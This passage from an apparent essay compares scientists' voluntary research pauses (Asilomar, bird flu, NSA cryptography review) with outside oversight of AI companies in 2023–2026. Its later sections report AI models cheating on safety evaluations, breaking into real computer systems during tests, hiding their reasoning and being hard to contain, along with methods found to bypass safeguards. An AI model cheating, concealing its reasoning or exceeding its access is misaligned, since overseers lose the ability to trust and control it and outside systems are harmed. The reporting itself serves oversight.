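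No scientist other than Rotblat is known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, even though the original reason for it had gone. Rotblat later said that many stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. AI researchers may also carry on after their reason for racing disappears, because by then they may have other reasons to continue.

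Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life trying to influence governments. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the conferences have continued since. Participants attend as private individuals and can offer governments only ideas and a discreet way to try them out on the other side.

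In 1962 American and Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences suggested monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed automatic earthquake detectors. The Soviet government took up the idea, but this did not settle the dispute over on-site inspections. American scientists also used the conferences to argue that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet scientists at first disagreed, but in 1972 their government signed a treaty limiting such defences. Historians give Pugwash some of the credit for the treaty, although both governments also wanted to save money. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

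That year Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theorists, called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons, but the weapons laboratories continued their work. Pugwash had asked governments for limits that would bind both sides, whereas Bethe asked individuals to give up their work even as their employers and rivals continued.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a younger biologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other scientists and could not rule out the danger, so he postponed the experiment. This is a clear case of persuasion, since Pollack had no power over him.

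By 1974 other laboratories had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. That July he and ten colleagues published a letter in leading journals. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

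The signers proposed an international meeting within months to decide what should happen next. They had no formal way to penalize anyone who refused to wait, but they had authority because they were giving up some of their own best experiments. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the method.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and scientists would still not do the most dangerous ones.

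NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A table from NIH (2026) lists them as a "term and condition of award", so universities must follow them to receive NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tested genetically altered cells on two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and NIH took away some of his grants. NIH also relaxed many of the rules during this period because experiments had not revealed the feared dangers.

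The guidelines have lasted nearly fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards, including germs that nobody has altered. The new policy would still apply as a condition of funding.

### Whether Asilomar was restraint without a threat

People who favour persuasion often cite Asilomar, and the pause itself is fairly good evidence that scientists will hold back without being threatened. When the pause began in July 1974, Congress had no bill on the subject, and most politicians had never heard of gene splicing. Berg had put off his own experiment three years earlier, after a telephone call.

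The 1975 meeting is weaker evidence that scientists hold back when asked. On its third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might have to pay damages if a laboratory worker fell ill, and that outsiders might regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The next day, after days of argument, nearly all of them accepted strict rules. Fear of legislation was probably not the only reason, because most had come expecting to agree on something. But it seems to have made them agree sooner, and perhaps to stricter rules than they would otherwise have chosen.

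Their fear was reasonable. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. Biologists lobbied against them, partly by pointing to the guidelines they already followed, and none of the bills became law.

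Legislation would have affected every biologist, including those who had behaved well. The threat of it therefore gave no single laboratory a special reason to obey, since one that cheated quietly would have faced the same law as everyone else. But each laboratory had a reason to watch the others, because one scandal could have led to legislation. This kind of pressure works in a small field where people know what their colleagues are doing, and would work less well among companies that hide their research from one another.

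NIH's money was a more direct form of pressure. NIH funded much of the work in the United States, and the 1974 letter had publicly asked it to step in, so a biologist who ignored the pause would have annoyed a likely future funder. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can hold back for seven months without an explicit threat, but the restraint that lasted for decades was backed by a funder that could, and sometimes did, punish people.

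### Bird flu and the rules on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory, or that someone would use the published method to make a weapon. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out the details.

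In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a self-imposed 60-day pause in this kind of work. They hoped to gain time to explain the work's benefits and let governments decide on safety rules. They were also under pressure, since the Dutch government was insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish.

The leading laboratories observed the pause, which lasted just over a year, about six times as long as planned. In January 2013 the researchers declared that it had served its purpose. They wanted to prepare for a natural pandemic, and several governments had finished their reviews. Laboratories with American funding still had to wait for new rules from the US government. By then both teams had published their results in full, because the advisory board had changed its mind, so the pause delayed further work but did not keep the method secret.

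The next pause came from the government. In 2014 American federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. Twenty-one projects halted, though NIH later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a system for reviewing proposals replaced it.

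A broader policy, published in May 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have made universities and funding agencies check much more research for these dangers. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ more harmful in certain ways. He also told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days, but they took more than fourteen months.

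The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal money for work likely to produce any of seven results that could seriously harm society. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. A researcher who fails to notice and report that a project has come under it can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules covered a short list of germs, whereas this policy is based on what the research might lead to.

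Scientists are finding that definition hard to apply. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training. A rule against AI research that "might" lead to self-improvement would probably meet the same objections.

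The rules were still unfinished when the government published the policy. The policy gave agencies 180 days, into January 2027, to issue guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the deadline as 120 days, or mid-November. According to NIH, the suspended projects must stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready. The halt began in May 2025, so it has lasted much longer than the pause at Asilomar, and the affected researchers had little choice about it.

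Privately funded work remains the largest gap. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar checks, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. Universities that receive federal money must also look for such work funded by others and report it every year, which gives the government some influence over research it does not fund. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is safe. Rules on synthetic DNA have a similar limit. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to pass a law to cover buyers without federal grants.

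### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already given up her own work towards a mirror cell. The scientists could not penalise anyone who ignored them, but they were asking researchers to give up little. Nobody expected to be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, and researchers could go on making individual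 mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs.

No one is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but this is little evidence that scientists are holding back, because nobody yet knows how to build one. Funders have begun to back the appeal for restraint. A footnote in the 2026 American policy extends the ban on federal funding to mirror organisms, nineteen months after the scientists made their appeal. Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

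The closest parallel to asking AI developers to stop before they reach recursive self-improvement is biologists' warning against creating mirror bacteria. In both cases the damage might be permanent, so nobody can safely find out by trying. But the biologists gave their warning while mirror bacteria were still a distant goal and nobody's salary or company depended on creating them. Anyone asking AI researchers to hold back would have had the same advantage in 2001 but no longer does.

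### Codes and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new methods of encryption, a subject governments had largely kept to themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that other countries would learn from these papers. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that discussing such work at an international meeting might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford University took legal advice and presented his group's papers anyway. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, one by a university professor, then withdrew them after protests.

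The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a law that would let the agency review papers before publication. A group of academics and officials instead recommended a voluntary system, which began in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the NSA while circulating them to colleagues, and the agency could ask for changes. A committee could advise on disputes, but authors remained free to publish.

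The NSA offered researchers a way to avoid legal trouble, and many probably also hoped to avoid the law that Inman wanted. Many sent the agency their papers, and it seems to have objected to only a few. George Davida, the professor whose invention the government had tried to keep secret, dissented from the group's report. Researchers in other countries had no reason to take part.

The arrangement worked for most of the 1980s, mainly because it required so little of researchers. Its weakness became obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods. Copies had already gone to reviewers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online, and the agency could do nothing. Voluntary review seems to have faded in the 1990s without anyone needing to break the agreement openly, as the field grew, businesses needed encryption and anyone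 could publish on the internet.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost most of their income. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Igor Domaradskij, once a senior figure in the Soviet biological weapons programme, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

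The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by setting up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it gave grants for civilian research to teams that included weapons scientists, and it made no threats. In *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (Schweitzer, 2012), the center's first director recalls that hundreds of Russian institutions sought funding and that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part.

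The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) gives later totals of about 74,000 participants of all kinds and more than $860 million spent on projects. That is less than $12,000 per participant, including equipment. The Russian part of the programme ended because the Russian government no longer wanted it. By 2011, when Russia gave formal notice that it would leave, it could pay its own scientists, and officials disliked having foreigners so deeply involved in its security laboratories.

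In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether such grants make scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003, and 21% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, half of the sample had received Western grants. Among these scientists, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of the others.

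With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who win grants are probably more successful and have less reason to leave. Ball and Gerber partly address this by showing that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, who had won a competition too. If the grants caused the whole gap and cost about $12,000 each, changing one scientist's mind cost roughly $90,000, which is far less than governments spend to prevent much smaller dangers.

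The survey probably missed many of the people who mattered most. Gerber and Ball (2008) explain in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* that it covered only institutes open to outsiders, all of which had already received some money from the Moscow centre. Russia's atomic ministry refused to let interviewers into its institutes. The interviewers also had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or far away, some of whom may have been the most willing to leave. Saying one would consider a job in North Korea is also very different from taking one. The US State Department, which helped run the Moscow centre, paid for the survey, although Gerber and Ball say it put no pressure on them.

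Other evidence is mixed. According to the National Academies, US auditors gave a generally favourable report in 1995 but warned that scientists might take the grants and still do weapons work in the rest of their time. A separate US Energy Department programme chose its scientists badly. In December 2007 the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the programme had paid many scientists who claimed no weapons experience. Bellona (2008) puts the share at more than half of the 6,450 scientists in the GAO's sample.

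Money worked here because the scientists were poor and the other offers were unattractive. AI researchers at leading companies are among the best-paid employees in the world, so a charity could not outbid their employers. Grants might still attract students and academics into safety research before a company hires them.

### When asking has worked

These requests differed in how many people had to agree and how much they gave up.

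| Request | Who had to agree | What they gave up | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Credit for a major discovery | About three weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American laboratories and journals | Prompt publication | Until wartime secrecy replaced it |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | The few laboratories with the method | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months |
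| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | One line of work | Just over a year |
| Cryptography papers, 1981 | A growing field in many countries | Some privacy, rarely a paper | Most of a decade |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody who could yet build one | A distant goal | Two years so far |

Restraint is much more likely to hold when few groups are involved. If each group independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 77% for five groups but only about 8% for fifty. In practice, groups watch one another, which can help or hurt. Joliot-Curie's refusal ended everyone else's restraint in 1939, while Boyer and Cohen's example probably made it easier for others to wait in 1974.

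The danger also has to seem real to the people who must stop. The French physicists feared Hitler as much as Szilard did but thought a bomb was far off. A year later the Americans still had no bomb, but the fall of France had made the threat feel immediate. In 1974 and 2012 the people asking were doing the dangerous work, so nobody could dismiss them as ignorant outsiders or rivals trying to catch up.

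Researchers also gave up little when they agreed to these requests. Gene splicers could do other experiments during their seven-month pause, and a cryptographer who sent a paper to the NSA usually lost nothing. The bird flu pause shows that researchers can keep to a short pause even when it is extended. But in each successful case researchers could expect to resume most of their work, and none of them gave up a goal that they badly wanted and were close to reaching.

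Where restraint lasted, a funder usually backed it. NIH could keep biologists to its guidelines for decades because so many of them needed its money. Most cryptographers did not depend on the NSA in this way, and its arrangement with them faded once they had better reasons to publish.

The cases are few, and several conditions usually occurred together, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. People also remember famous successes better than requests that everyone ignored. Still, the comparison is not encouraging for AI. There are few leading developers, and many of their researchers take the danger seriously. But solving the safety problem might require a pause of several years, just as the companies were approaching the goal they have spent billions of dollars to reach. No single body funds them the way NIH funded biology. An envoy who wanted that kind of backing would have to win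 over many investors and customers, or the handful of companies that make advanced chips.

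## What outside reviewers have seen and changed at AI companies

Since 2023, people outside the AI companies have tried to influence them by publishing appeals, collecting promises, testing models and, from October 2026, working inside one company's offices. Few of them could penalise a company that ignored them, so the results give some idea of what an envoy could achieve.

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

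In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if companies would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

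The signers had no access to the companies' plans and offered them nothing in return. No leading developer announced a pause. Google revealed in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Altman told a Senate committee in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. That was close to what the letter asked for, but he had criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. The company was probably following its own schedule and would have paused anyway, so its actions that summer don't on their own show that the letter had an effect.

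Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, told the *Guardian* that September that company leaders had privately said they would like to slow down but could not do it alone. If they meant it, they lacked assurance that rivals would stop too, which a letter could not provide. Tegmark also thought the letter had helped make politicians take notice. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety two months later, although ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already given governments a reason to take an interest.

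### The promises made in Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody had the power to inspect the companies.

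In 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline, but xAI published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a first summary of the model's safety tests. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its promises, which the company denied.

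The companies have thus mostly kept their promise to put something in writing, but their promise to stop is much harder to judge because no signatory is known to have abandoned a model for being intolerably risky. Either no model has reached that level of risk, or the companies have set the threshold where they do not expect to reach it.

Outsiders deserve much of the credit for the companies' safety frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer decides in advance what protections it will need before its models reach certain abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after consulting ARC Evals, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own versions by the Seoul summit. Companies would probably have written safety policies anyway, but perhaps without thresholds that outsiders could hold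 them to.

### Government testers

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release, though no law required them to.

The testers found faults, which the companies then fixed. In 2025 the American institute showed OpenAI how an attacker could combine two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to take control of that computer. OpenAI repaired them within one business day. British and American testers also found a general method for bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic redesigned part of those safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Both companies would have wanted to fix such faults whoever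 found them. The testers found them before a criminal did, and they did not ask either company to give up anything it wanted.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do, which makes the results harder to trust. In the institute's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated computer system, and the rules forbid certain shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

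NIST, the American standards agency, found similar behaviour when it searched records of earlier tests. Some agents had looked up information about the answer that they would not have had in real work. NIST's reviewers confirmed each case by hand but warned that they might have missed others. A model that gets a high score by cheating may be less capable and less trustworthy than it looks, so a tester who reads only the scores can misjudge both.

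Testing can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. On 4 August 2026, the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A company's own testers might have been slower to disclose the incident.

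### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its critics

In its first scaling policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and requires regular public risk reports.

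Chris Painter of METR read a draft of the change in advance and told TIME that it was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to avoid a catastrophe. He could comment on the draft but couldn't block the change. The original promise had lasted about two and a half years. It was easy to make in 2023, when Anthropic's models were far from having the most dangerous abilities in the policy, and became harder to keep as they got closer.

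On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", saying it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, which raises the question of why the statement names only Anthropic.

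Anthropic answers this kind of criticism by arguing that the whole industry should slow down together. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had made that case in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that he repeated the point the day after the statement, when the company listed its shares. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed up 17% that day, so the statement evidently did not deter many investors.

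The critics are right that Anthropic now promises less than it did. Its defence is also reasonable, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence over those that continue. But any company in a race can say the same, and outsiders cannot tell from the argument whether Anthropic would really stop if the others did. Anthropic could make its willingness to stop more believable by accepting a disadvantage before its rivals do. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and said that Anthropic would begin immediately.

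### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew over about a year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of the company's report, including passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second.

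METR made its sharpest criticism in a review from May. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and its results showed little about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could fully automate it.

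METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR got Anthropic to correct its report, and wrote a second review that allowed for the corrections it expected. Even with those corrections, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company had not adequately supported its case.

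In October 2026 METR examined a different danger, that Anthropic's models might pursue aims their makers would reject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The company could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. It suggested small changes, and the reviewers did not alter their conclusions.

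The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

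The reviewers could not establish that the models had no hidden aims, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. This limits how much anyone should learn from their verdict. Suppose that, before the review, there was a 10% chance that the risk was high. Suppose also that reviewers would call it low 95% of the time if it was low and 60% of the time if it was high. After they call it low, the chance that it is high is

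(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95)

or about 6.6%. If they would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Better methods would therefore make the same verdict far more reassuring.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and that it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information. Anthropic said it made redactions to the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research so that confidential information would not help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and which of its conclusions depended on the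 missing evidence.

The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was probably true, but it would have left readers less worried than the company's own researchers were.

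### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a building where some company employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

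METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to report the miscounted survey answer or call the evidence far from adequate. METR's weak position would matter if it found something that Anthropic badly wanted to hide or ignore. METR could publish its conclusion and stop working with Anthropic, but it would then lose its access, and Anthropic could carry on.

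Even with full independence, METR would face another problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standard safety claims that outsiders can check. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers may have accidentally trained their models to do well on the existing tests without making them safer.

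Companies can also change the standards they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. There are good reasons to revise a threshold as people learn more, but a reviewer has trouble showing that a company has crossed a threshold if the company can change it.

### Accidents, and the slowdown that followed

METR's most useful contribution in 2026 may have been prompting Anthropic to find a break-in it had missed, before METR had reviewed anything. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems on three occasions, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that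 this set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It might have discovered the fourth case eventually, but it had not done so in seven months, and it looked again because it was preparing for a visitor. The incident also shows a weakness in reviews based on a company's own account. When METR reviewed the risk report on Opus 4.6 in February and March, the January break-in was already in Anthropic's files, but nobody knew about it.

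All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

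Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training for safety after that summer's incidents. This was closer to what the 2023 letter had requested than anything the companies had done before, but they did it because of accidents with their own models, not because of an appeal. Outsiders still had some influence, because the British institute reported one of the incidents and years of warnings had helped people interpret them. Without those warnings, managers might have treated the break-ins as ordinary security failures, fixed the connection and carried on training.

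### A public ranking of models that cheat

Outsiders can test a model that a company sells without the company's permission. In 2025 the security start-up Gray Swan and the British institute invited the public to attack 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave, and that about 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest, so an embarrassing result did not immediately damage any one company.

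Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker lists models by name and includes the share of runs in which each one cheated on its task, across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

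Cheating rates differ widely between models, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. Google has a model near each end of the table, so the difference does not depend only on how much a company cares about safety. Even the lowest rate is a problem for a company that uses agents to do its research. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of tasks and each task was independent, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%.

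The tracker is too new to have changed what any company does. A ranking like this could give customers a reason to prefer honest models, and it gives the companies near the bottom something specific to fix. But those companies could also train their models to behave well only in scenarios like Gray Swan's. And the public can test only released models, while the first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear in unreleased ones.

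### What employees told Axios

Most of what the public knows about the unreleased models comes from employees. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI talked to Axios. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

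These sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a journalist. But there were many of them, and they had seen systems that almost no outside reviewer had seen. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, an envoy most needs to persuade the executives, since many of the researchers already agree.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is correct and important. One idea under discussion was to reserve the strongest models for use inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would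 also let those models do AI research where fewer people could watch them.

Neither company promised to stop training. The delay Anthropic described came before the Axios report, so the report cannot have caused it. OpenAI did not say whether its staff's fears had led to the new requirements. The employees may have had more influence in private meetings than through the press, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

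### The request to pause code-breaking research

The closest thing to a direct test of asking AI companies to hold back research came at the end of 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story of 3 December. The National Security Agency had reportedly asked both companies several weeks earlier to stop this research, and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

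VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the talks had begun in the summer and that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They planned to move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They did not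 announce a pause. They argued that the research would give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The government did not object in public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised their cooperation. Three days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. The companies may therefore have paused quietly, agreed to something less, or never received the request as newspapers described it.

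The request had an unusually good chance of succeeding. Only two or three companies had to agree, the danger was specific, and they could drop this line of research and still sell everything else they make. The agency making the request also knew more about codes than they did. When the same agency asked academics in the 1980s to let it review their papers, the field was much larger and more scattered. If these companies still would not publicly commit to a pause, a request to stop improving their main products would be much less likely to succeed.

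The case also doesn't show whether asking alone works. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects officials to judge its next model has a reason to keep them happy, even if they only make requests. This casts some doubt on how voluntary the government's other testing had become by then.

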